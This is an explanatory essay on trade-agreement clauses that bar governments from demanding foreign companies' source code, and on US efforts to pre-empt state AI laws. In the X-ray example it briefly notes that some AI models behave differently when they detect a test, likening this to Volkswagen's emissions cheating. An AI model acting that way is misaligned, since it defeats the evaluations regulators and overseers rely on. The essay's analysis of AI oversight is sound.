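A source code clause is a trade rule that forbids governments to demand a foreign company's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, as a condition of doing business. Under the many trade agreements that include one, a government has less freedom to inspect foreign software than an insurer, who may insist on inspecting a customer's AI system before covering it. The clause affects people harmed by an AI system only indirectly, by limiting what a regulator may ask to see.

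Governments concluded 353 free trade agreements between 2000 and 2020, and 188 of them had rules relevant to digital trade (Irion, 2022, *Algorithms Off-limits?*). Binding source code clauses first appeared in 2018. The clause in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, is one of the strictest.

### Article 19.16

The clause is Article 19.16 of the treaty's chapter on digital trade. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, the Canadian government's edition, gives the text. Its first paragraph has four parts:

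- No government may require "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software".
- The ban protects software that a person or company from one of the other two countries owns.
- It extends to "an algorithm expressed in that source code".
- It applies when the government makes access a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software, or a product that contains it.

The treaty defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or getting a result. If it didn't cover algorithms, a regulator might have been able to demand a program's method, such as the steps it uses to rank loan applicants, without demanding the code. The EU's source code clauses don't mention algorithms. Irion doubts that the difference matters much, because the ordinary meaning of "source code" already includes an algorithm written as code.

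It is less clear how the article applies to a large AI model, whose behavior depends mostly on its weights. Nobody wrote the weights in a programming language, and they don't set out steps that a person could follow, so on a plain reading, a government that asked for them would not be asking for source code. Irion notes, however, that the ordinary meaning of source code can include code that machines generate, so a trade panel might stretch the term to cover weights.

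As an exception, the second paragraph lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve its code and hand it over for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. The chapter also doesn't cover government purchasing, so a public hospital could require access to the code in its contract.

### One complaint or every product

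Suppose an American company sells Canadian hospitals a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. A Winnipeg hospital reports that the program missed eleven cases, all on X-rays from the same make of scanner. Canada's health regulator opens an investigation and orders the company to hand over the code that prepares images for the model. The exception to the source code clause allows this order because the regulator wants the code for one investigation and keeps it confidential.

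The regulator then worries about the forty other programs on the market, and proposes that a government laboratory test the code of every diagnostic program before hospitals may buy it. Although this rule treats Canadian and foreign companies alike, the first paragraph still forbids it because it makes access to code a condition of sale.

Canada would have two arguments left. It could claim that each laboratory test is an "examination" of a specific product. That reading is possible, but a trade panel would probably reject it because it would allow almost any demand for source code. Canada could also rely on the treaty's general exception for measures necessary to protect human health, but it would have to prove necessity. The United States could convincingly answer that the laboratory could run each program on several thousand X-rays with known diagnoses and never look at the code.

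For the scanner problem, that answer is probably right, provided the test images came from enough makes of scanner. It works less well for software that behaves differently during a test. Irion gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars were programmed to cheat on emissions tests. American academics found the section responsible by reading the code. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, but reading their source code would reveal little about why. An inspector would learn more from the weights and from running the model in many settings, which Article 19.16 mostly does not restrict.

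### Irion's critique

Irion mainly argues that the clause permits investigations after something has gone wrong but obstructs general rules meant to prevent it. The exceptions in American agreements apply case by case, so a law requiring code audits or certification for a whole class of products would break the ban. The government would then have to prove that the law falls under the general exceptions, at a time when countries have not yet agreed how to govern algorithms and there are few international standards to cite.

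She adds that the exceptions name only regulators and courts. Academics, journalists and independent auditors have found many of the known faults in algorithms, but the exceptions would not cover a law that gave them access to code.

Irion's most surprising conclusion is that the clause also protects companies from having to open their application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which other software sends a program inputs and receives its outputs, because programmers write APIs in source code too. Auditors use APIs to test a system thoroughly without inspecting its internals. If she is right, the reply about the X-rays is somewhat weaker, because the laboratory would need the company's consent to use its easiest method of testing. This part of her case is less convincing, however, because a regulator who sends an image through an API and reads the result has not obviously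 gained access to the code behind it.

Irion based the article on a study she wrote for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, and a $5,000 subgrant came through the American campaign group Public Citizen. Both organisations have a position on the question, but the legal argument rests on the treaty texts, which anyone can check.

### The case for the clause

Some governments, with China the usual example, have required foreign companies to reveal valuable technology to officials or a local partner before entering their markets. A company can't take back its code once a competitor has read it. Supporters see the clause as a defence against this practice, and ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago*, from a think tank that favours open digital markets, lists it among the treaty's most important commitments. Another argument for the clause is that a government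 laboratory holding the code of every medical program on the market would be an attractive target for hackers.

Irion argues that TRIPS, the 1994 trade agreement on intellectual property, already protects software through copyright and trade secret law, and that a source code rule would fit better there. TRIPS requires governments to protect trade secrets against dishonest competitors, but it doesn't clearly stop a government from demanding a secret before it issues a licence, so a source code clause adds some protection.

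Her other answer is harder to rebut. Nobody accuses the EU, Japan, Britain or the United States of forcing companies to give up technology, yet they put the clause into agreements with one another to make it standard practice and strengthen their position in later negotiations. China isn't a party to USMCA, and it opposed a similar clause at the WTO. The agreements therefore restrain the governments least likely to steal code, which hope to restrain others eventually.

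How much a source code clause restricts a regulator depends on its exceptions. The EU's agreement with Britain lets a regulator demand code under laws on the safety of internet users, a wider exception than any in Article 19.16. The EU had signed source code clauses before it passed the AI Act, and the Act mostly fits them. National authorities may demand the source code of a high-risk system only with stated reasons, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. Legislators could therefore write a demanding AI law while respecting a source code clause, but the Act's text can't show whether they would have written a stronger law without one.

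### Who writes trade agreements

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), part of the president's executive office, negotiates US trade agreements. It usually keeps drafts confidential until the governments have settled the text, because other governments would hold out for any fallback position it revealed. That is a good reason to hide the lowest tariff a country would accept, but a weaker one for hiding a rule like Article 19.16, which limits later legislation for as long as the treaty lasts. The WTO's talks on digital trade were also closed to the public, and some governments classified their proposals. The public first saw a combined draft through a leak.

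Some outsiders see the drafts much earlier. Congress created a system of advisory committees in the Trade Act of 1974, and members with security clearance can read confidential texts and comment on them. A Washington Post analysis in 2014 counted 566 advisers, of whom 306 came from companies and 174 from trade associations, so business supplied 85 percent. The count predates USMCA and covers every product, so it doesn't show how many advisers spoke for software companies. Still, the share is far above the 55 percent that Corporate Europe Observatory estimated for the European committee on AI standards. The American system compares well with that committee in that the government publishes the advisers' names and officials write the text.

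Legislatures get involved in trade agreements late. For USMCA, Congress used trade promotion authority, a procedure under which it sets objectives beforehand and then votes yes or no on the whole agreement without amending it. Legislators can still bargain before the vote. In 2019 House Democrats held out until the three governments changed the provisions on labour, enforcement and medicines, but the source code clause stayed as it was. The House then approved the agreement by 385 votes to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10. These votes are weak evidence of what legislators thought about the source code clause, though its supporters cite them as a mandate. Each member voted on the whole agreement, and some may have cared only about other parts, such as its effect on car factories.

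In this process, officials choose whether to consult regulators who would later need the code or patients whom faulty software might harm. Companies that own software have a permanent channel into the process, and a demand for code would hurt them first.

### The reversal of 2023

The United States had pressed for a source code clause at the WTO, where more than 80 members were negotiating common rules for electronic commerce. In October 2023, President Biden's trade office, USTR, withdrew its support for that clause and for proposals to protect cross-border data flows and stop governments from requiring local data storage. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* reports that USTR told congressional leaders it wanted to "provide enough policy space" for debate at home. That December, Katherine Tai, then the US trade representative, said she had not wanted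 to get ahead of the debate on regulating technology companies, and that advances in AI had been a wake-up call for her.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, praised the move as a defeat for lobbyists who used trade deals to undermine competition policy. Ron Wyden, the Democratic chair of the Senate committee responsible for trade, called it a "win for China". Republicans on that committee complained that USTR had misled Congress, and the US Chamber of Commerce warned of harm to American workers. Meredith Broadbent, who wrote the CSIS article and opposed the decision, found no sign that USTR had consulted other agencies, except perhaps the Justice Department. Around the same time, American officials signed a G7 statement that opposed digital protectionism and supported the WTO talks, so the government's position was not entirely settled.

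The reversal is good evidence that trade negotiations don't always have to produce a source code clause. The forum's procedure and most of its participants stayed the same, but its largest member changed sides because the people running one office had changed their minds. The procedure made this easy, though, because it required no vote or public consultation, and a later administration needed neither to change back.

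The WTO negotiators continued without the American proposals, and the draft they published in July 2024 had no source code clause. Sixty-seven members signed the resulting agreement in March 2026. ITIF considers it a much weaker version of the USMCA chapter.

### Ten agreements with one clause

The second Trump administration restored the clause through bilateral treaties called Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. Most of them offer a country lower US tariffs than it would otherwise face, in return for a long list of changes to its own rules. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, compares the ten concluded by August 2026, with Malaysia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Jordan, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. All ten contain a source code clause. CCIA hopes the agreements will serve as a template.

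Each country promises, in nearly identical wording, not to require American companies to provide "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. This covers much more than Article 19.16. Even if weights are not source code, a developer's unpublished weights are surely proprietary knowledge.

The exception was not expanded to match, and still refers only to source code and the algorithms expressed in it. If a regulator in Guatemala investigated a chatbot that had given dangerous medical advice, the treaty would expressly let it demand the chatbot's code, which would explain little, but the treaty doesn't mention the more useful weights. The regulator could argue that the ban doesn't apply because an order in an investigation isn't a condition of doing business. That seems a reasonable reading, but Guatemala would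 have no neutral panel to confirm it.

Under USMCA, a government that objects to another's conduct can take the dispute to a panel of independent experts. Under the new agreements, a government that believes the other side has broken a promise should seek consultations when practicable and may then act under its own law, which for the United States can mean imposing a tariff. Bangladesh's agreement is the most explicit, allowing the United States to restore the old tariff on all Bangladeshi goods if consultations fail. So in practice, the United States will probably decide what a phrase such as "specific investigation" means, and a small country's regulator may avoid source code requests that the United States might dispute.

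The terms differ for a few countries. Bangladesh's ban covers only involuntary transfers. Unlike most of the others, Jordan's text has no explicit exception for government purchasing. Malaysia has the widest set of exceptions.

### The Malaysian text

President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed their agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The table compares its source code clause, as given in the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia*, with the one in USMCA.

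| | USMCA, Article 19.16 | Malaysian agreement, Article 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All three governments | Malaysia |
| What they may not demand | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Any particular technology, production process, source code or other proprietary knowledge |
| Specific investigations | Allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Government purchasing | Outside the whole chapter | Outside the article |
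| Critical infrastructure | No exception in the article | Government may require access to the software |
| Changes to make code lawful | No exception in the article | Government may require them |
| Financial stability rules | No exception in the article | Outside the article |
| If the parties disagree | Independent panel | Each acts under its own law |

The ban begins "Malaysia shall not" and protects "U.S. persons", so a Malaysian company selling software in the United States does not get the same protection. Much of the rest of the agreement is also one-sided. Stock reports in *Malaysia and the United States* that the trade minister who oversaw the deal conceded, before he left office, that it was lopsided.

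The exceptions would help a Malaysian regulator in some important cases. If an American AI system managed part of the electricity grid, the government could require access to the software to the extent the grid needed it to function. A bank regulator could ask for the code of a lending program. Two of the exceptions resemble terms in the CPTPP, an older Pacific trade agreement that Malaysia had already joined. Its source code clause excludes critical infrastructure and lets governments require changes to unlawful code. Malaysia's negotiators probably started from those terms. If so, an agreement Malaysia had signed earlier, in a forum with more members, gave it terms to rely on when it negotiated alone with a much larger partner.

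Article 2.2 may matter as much for AI as the source code clause. It obliges Malaysia to admit American goods that meet applicable US or international standards, or have passed US or international testing procedures, "without additional conformity assessment requirements". American approval would therefore be enough for an X-ray machine with built-in AI. Malaysia could not require a further test before import to check whether the machine worked as well on Malaysian patients as on the Americans in the original trials. The article covers goods, so it might not apply to software that a hospital downloads.

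The European Commission could reject an international AI management standard over its definition of risk, but Malaysia would have much less room to refuse an American product on such grounds. Because the article accepts American standards as they stand, Malaysia could require less of American imports if Washington relaxed one of those standards.

The agreement does say, in a footnote to its digital trade article, that Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest. Malaysia must also publish proposed regulations and consult interested people on them, including foreigners. American software companies would therefore have a right to comment on a Malaysian AI rule, although the Malaysian public had no comparable chance to comment on the agreement. In November 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry defended the agreement and promised to implement it in accordance with Malaysian law and the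 national interest (MITI, 2025).

### Whether the agreement binds Malaysia

The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures. In February 2026 the ministry confirmed that the agreement would not apply before then, according to The Star's *ART only comes into force after Malaysia, US exchange notices, says MITI* (2026).

Two weeks later the bargain behind it fell apart. Trump had imposed the tariffs under an emergency powers act, and on 20 February the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorise them. Malaysia had accepted a 19 percent tariff, with no tariff on 1,711 categories of goods that made up about 12 percent of its exports to the United States. After the ruling, the White House replaced the emergency tariffs with a temporary 10 percent duty under a different law. The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US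 trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) reports that on 15 March Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the pact "null and void".

That was a statement to the press. Five days later an American official said Washington had received no notice that Malaysia was leaving (The Diplomat, *Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal*, 2026). Stock describes Malaysia as the first country in the region to formally leave such a deal, but later events don't support this. In June the government asked a court to throw out a case that five opposition MPs had brought over the agreement (The Star, *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal*, 2026). In July, Johari promised to assess the pact and involve MPs before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

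By 1 December Johari was relying on the agreement to limit US tariffs. The United States already imposed a 10 percent tariff on Malaysian goods over forced labour and was considering another 18 percent over excess factory capacity. Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reports that he reminded parliament of the agreement's 19 percent cap. The cap offers little protection even if the agreement takes effect, because Article 7.4 lets either side impose extra tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices.

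The agreement is signed but not in force. Under international law, a signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, but it need not carry out the individual articles. A Malaysian regulator who demanded an American company's source code today would therefore not breach Article 3.4. The government might still discourage such a demand while it hoped to enforce the tariff cap, and outsiders might not hear about it.

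### USMCA after July 2026

Article 19.16, the source code clause in USMCA, still binds the United States, Canada and Mexico. The treaty required the three governments to decide on 1 July 2026 whether to extend it for another 16 years, and the United States declined to extend it in its present form. CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026) reports that the agreement stays in force until 2036 unless the governments strike another deal, and that they will now review it every year.

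Since then, the talks have mostly been about other things. In November, the main obstacles between Ottawa and Washington were cars, steel, aluminium and lumber, according to Percival's *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal* (2026). On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026) reported that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, saw a chance of an interim agreement among the three countries. A source code clause can remain in an agreement through such negotiations because few people are thinking about it.

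ITIF wants the annual reviews to update the chapter and add AI to it. Its proposals would lower barriers to adopting AI, protect companies from discriminatory rules and align the three countries' export controls. ITIF also wants to narrow the exemption for government purchasing, though its complaint there is about data storage. None of these changes would add protection for people harmed by AI.

### AI risks that trade rules address

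The AI risks that trade rules address directly are those to the companies that make the technology. The rules protect a developer against a government that wants its code, favours a local rival or taxes foreign software more heavily. The Malaysian text also requires the country to align with all unilateral US export controls, which cover advanced AI chips. This requirement is the closest the text comes to a rule on who may build powerful AI, and it serves US national security. Chip controls might keep a dangerous capability from a hostile government, but they don't make permitted models safer.

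USMCA also requires governments to regulate in some areas. Each must have laws against online fraud and laws that protect personal information, both of which could apply to AI systems. On cybersecurity, governments need only "endeavor" to use risk-based approaches, and the agreement favors these and industry consensus standards over detailed regulation, so hacking risks from AI would go back to the standards bodies.

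Article 19.17 could affect who pays for harm from AI. It stops governments from holding an online service liable as if it had written what its users post. The protection does not cover information that the service wholly or partly created or developed. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its operator would probably not be protected, although the operator of a search engine that summarises other people's pages could argue that it is.

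These texts impose no duty on AI developers concerning discrimination, unsafe advice or the catastrophic risks covered by California's law. They affect the regulation of such risks by limiting what a regulator may ask for. The limit would not have stopped California's law or most of the European code of practice, because neither depends on seeing source code. It is a greater obstacle to rules that require access to a model before sale. Under the AI Act, for example, a certifier assessing a face recognition system may demand the trained model as a last resort. Article 19.16 arguably permits that because a trained model isn't source code, but the wording in the ten new agreements would put that in doubt.

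Some trade agreements contain positive commitments on AI. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, has no source code clause, but it has an article on AI under which the governments will endeavour to promote ethical and governance frameworks for safe and responsible use. The article only requires governments to try, so it would not force them to regulate. It does show that trade negotiators can address AI governance when the participating governments want them to, and that the forum's mandate is less of a barrier than its usual membership.

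The United States can also press other governments on AI rules without a treaty. In 2025, its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code of practice. It has so far reached only framework deals with the EU and South Korea, which CCIA expects to shape later binding agreements. The Korean deal of November 2025 included a promise not to discriminate against American companies in rules on digital services. Korea's AI Basic Act took effect two months later, and an American developer could appeal to that promise if it found the Act harsher on foreign companies than on Korean rivals. The EU framework is milder on this subject and mainly commits the two sides to cooperate on technical standards.

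Tariffs give Washington bargaining power. In November 2026 USTR was preparing new duties for individual countries, partly to replace those the Supreme Court had struck down, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs after excess industrial capacity probe* (2026). The EU was among the partners facing increases. The official reason is excess industrial capacity, which has nothing to do with AI. But a government that wants to protect its car exports could be tempted to make concessions on its AI rules, much as developing countries accepted TRIPS in return for concessions on textiles and farm goods.

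## The attempt to override US state AI laws

Source code clauses limit what foreign governments can demand of American AI companies, and since May 2025 Republican leaders in Washington have tried to limit what US states can demand too. They have pursued this through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, lawsuits and, with some Democrats, ordinary legislation. Congress had not passed any such limits by early December 2026.

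Pre-emption means a higher level of government overriding the laws of a lower one. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can expressly forbid state laws on a subject, or a court can infer from a conflict that the state law must give way. Congress can set a standard that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage, or set one and bar states from writing their own, as with cars' fuel economy. A moratorium bars states from regulating but puts no federal rule in place.

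A company that sells one model in fifty states has reason to want a single rule. Some differences between states are easy to handle. California generally gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer can meet the shorter deadline everywhere. Differing definitions are more expensive because lawyers must work out state by state whether a product is covered, and that expense is harder for a small firm to absorb than for Google.

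A company might also prefer no rule at all. Nathan Leamer runs the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, an industry-funded political network. In an interview reprinted in BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, he confirmed that the group supports pre-emption even without new federal protections against AI harms, because he thinks existing laws on fraud and product liability are enough. If states are barred from acting and Congress doesn't act, people who want more protection have no forum in which to seek it. Schattschneider considered denying people a forum one of the surest ways to stop a conflict.

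### The budget bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban.

The bill used budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits Senate debate to 20 hours and needs only a simple majority, not the 60 votes most bills need. Every provision in such a bill must concern federal money. A plain ban on state laws doesn't, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made it a condition of funding. According to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025), states could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell,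 the committee's senior Democrat, argued that far more money was at stake. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), she accused Cruz of holding the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme, known as BEAD, "hostage".

Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some child-safety laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal and proposed deleting the provision. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to do so, according to Alvarez (2025), writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted for deletion once his compromise had collapsed. The sponsors had used reconciliation to avoid needing 60 votes, but it also lets senators force votes on amendments, which made it easy for opponents to single out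 the ban.

### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, which makes it attractive to anyone with a provision that might fail as a separate bill. Negotiators from the two chambers settle the final text, and members then usually vote on all of it without amendments. In November 2025 Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, circulated pre-emption language for the bill. On 2 December, two days before the expected release of the full bill, Adams (2025) reported that the exact wording was still unknown.

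The opposition came largely from the sponsors' own party. The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, lists the Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas among the opponents, along with more than 200 state legislators who signed a letter. Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in* (2025). Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the attempt rushed and accused the industry of trying to "sneak preemption through Congress" (MacKenzie, in *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA*).

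### The executive order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that needed no vote and no public comment. It told:

- the attorney general to set up a litigation task force that would do nothing but fight state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and to deny those states the BEAD money left over after building networks;
- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state rules on what AI models say;
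- White House advisers to draft a federal law for Congress.

Alan Butler, who directs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces EPIC's objections to each federal move since. Butler is right about the order itself, which repeals no state laws. It threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of money, and a legislature may give in to a threat that would fail in court.

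The order told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. It put no such limit on the litigation task force.

### Lawsuits without a ruling

The first test was Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, which the order had singled out. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that the department objected, among other things, to the law's exemption for systems meant to increase diversity. The department argued that this exemption allowed unequal treatment by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires. Its argument had little to do with a national market, and winning with it would not have shown that the federal government can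 override state AI laws in general.

Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. In July the FTC published a proposed policy statement that still used the old law as the example of one that federal rules would override. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that legislators had already repealed it. EPIC answered that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law.

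The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people. xAI sued on free-speech grounds on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not assess whether the free-speech argument was likely to succeed, and xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ban resembles the child-safety laws the White House had promised to leave alone, though it also protects adults.

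### From a moratorium to a federal standard

In March 2026 the White House published the proposals its order had called for, seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". Blackburn, who had killed the moratorium, released her own draft, which would override some state laws but keep some state consumer protection powers (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Neither was likely to get 60 votes in the Senate. Jung (2026), a lawyer at the free-market group TechFreedom, concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that pre-emption would need support from both parties.

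The two most serious bills have had bipartisan support. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would ban state laws about AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors.

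| Attempt | State laws it targeted | State laws it spared |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, last version (June 2025) | AI laws in states that took the money, for five years | Some child-safety laws, if they did not burden AI unduly |
| Defence bill (November 2025) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Executive order (December 2025) | "Onerous" AI laws | Child safety, data centres and state purchasing, but only in the proposals to Congress |
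| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Laws that do not single out model development |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' duties on catastrophic risk: transparency, audits and incident reports | Laws protecting minors, general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and state purchasing |

The sponsors narrowed their targets as they moved from procedures that hid the text to one that made it public. They probably did this mostly because they needed Democratic votes, but publishing the text also contributed, because opponents could object to particular clauses.

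The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The clause bars "new" state obligations, which could be read as leaving existing laws alone, but the summary makes it fairly clear that the sponsors intend it to cover these three.

The federal duties would be stricter than California's. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit, a requirement that California's legislators removed from their own bill. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would also need a licensed outside body to continually assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophe. SB 53 caps fines at $1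 million per violation, while the federal fines could reach $1 million per violation per day for breaking the audit, reporting and assessment duties, and $10 million per violation per day for defying a suspension order.

The bill also repeats SB 53's weakest point, the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer. The bill would let a Commerce official raise the threshold, which would cover even fewer models, but not lower it.

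### One rule or fifty

Supporters of a national rule argue that AI is sold across state lines, so a law passed in California affects Texans who can't vote there. The federal government also employs experts on nuclear and biological weapons, which few state agencies do. That is a good argument for federal rules on catastrophic risk, but a weaker one for federal control of matters such as how landlords use AI to screen tenants.

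The economic case is harder to assess. S&P Global (2025) reported an estimate by CCIA, the technology industry association, that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how much future state laws would slow the use of AI. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said that a patchwork of state laws would "slow us in the race against China".

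State legislators reply that states can experiment. Kristen Gonzalez, a Democratic state senator in New York, described the states as "idea beds" for federal legislation (Pluribus News). The FRONTIER Act is an example. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same $1 billion threshold as California's SB 53, nearly the same casualty figure and the same three kinds of dangerous behaviour, so Congress is working from a text that California tested first. States have also been faster. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models while Congress was still debating whether to let them.

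Opponents of the 2025 attempts objected mainly that Congress offered nothing in place of the laws it would remove. Tom Kemp, who heads California's privacy regulator, warned that the proposals would "rob millions of Californians of rights they already enjoy" (IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*). Public Citizen made a similar complaint about the June draft, which would have left oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass AI protections (*Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, 2026). The objection is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which offers a substitute for the laws it displaces and leaves most others alone. Relying on one office is still a danger, because a Commerce Secretary could choose not to act on a dangerous model, although state attorneys general could still sue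 over the developer's other duties.

### Trade talks as another route

Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against both pre-emption and digital trade rules, argues that the industry is using trade agreements "to a similar end". Its *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* (2025) examines what technology associations asked for before the 2026 review of USMCA. CCIA wanted to stop governments from requesting a model's weights as a condition of market access, and several groups wanted governments to rely on voluntary, industry-led standards.

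Industry bodies defend such rules as protection against governments that favour local rivals or force companies to hand over technology, though Canada and Mexico are not usually accused of either.

Public Citizen's comparison fits other countries better than it fits the United States. The treaty's source code clause protects software owned by companies from the other two countries, so OpenAI could not use it against California. Under the US law that implements the treaty, only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for breaching the treaty. That protects states less than it used to, because the administration already has a task force for suing them. Trade rules go further than pre-emption in one respect, because they commit Congress as well as the states. A later Congress that wanted regulators to inspect model weights would have to break a treaty promise or renegotiate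 it.

### What the states did

The threats did not stop state legislators. They had introduced more AI bills by mid-June 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank cited in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month Trump signed his order, Illinois passed its law the following May, and Minnesota passed its ban.

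The number of bills introduced is a poor measure of federal pressure's effect, though, because most bills die anyway and pressure often works before a vote. A legislator who drops a bill after a call from Washington leaves little evidence of the reason. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes the White House directly pressuring Republican allies in Florida and Utah.

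Colorado is the clearest case of a state weakening a law under federal attack. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025 under pressure from Colorado businesses, so the lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

States can also act without passing AI laws. On 14 October attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI under their existing laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests (Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). The FRONTIER Act would not override laws of this kind. The suits give some support to Leamer's view that existing law can deal with AI harms, though his backers probably would have preferred a different approach.

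### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Its main rival, Public First, supports regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic, so the dispute was partly between AI companies.

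Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in election filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, the New York assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, lost his primary for a seat in Congress. He said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue, but legislators elsewhere may have concluded that writing an AI law can prompt opponents to spend millions of dollars against them.

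Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, spending $7.4 million by 26 October while its network held $34 million in cash. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, including the PACs' biggest bet, in South Carolina (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Republicans lost in many places that year for reasons unrelated to AI, so Public First overstated the results when it called them a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

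The elections matter more for who will write the next bill. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that would turn its ceiling into a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. Trump could still veto the bill.

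A federal floor is harder to apply to AI laws than to the minimum wage, where anyone can see which number is higher. If a state gave developers less time to report an incident than federal law did, but defined incidents more narrowly, someone would have to decide which law protected people more, and companies would have good reason to take the question to court.

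## One risk in every forum: discrimination by hiring software

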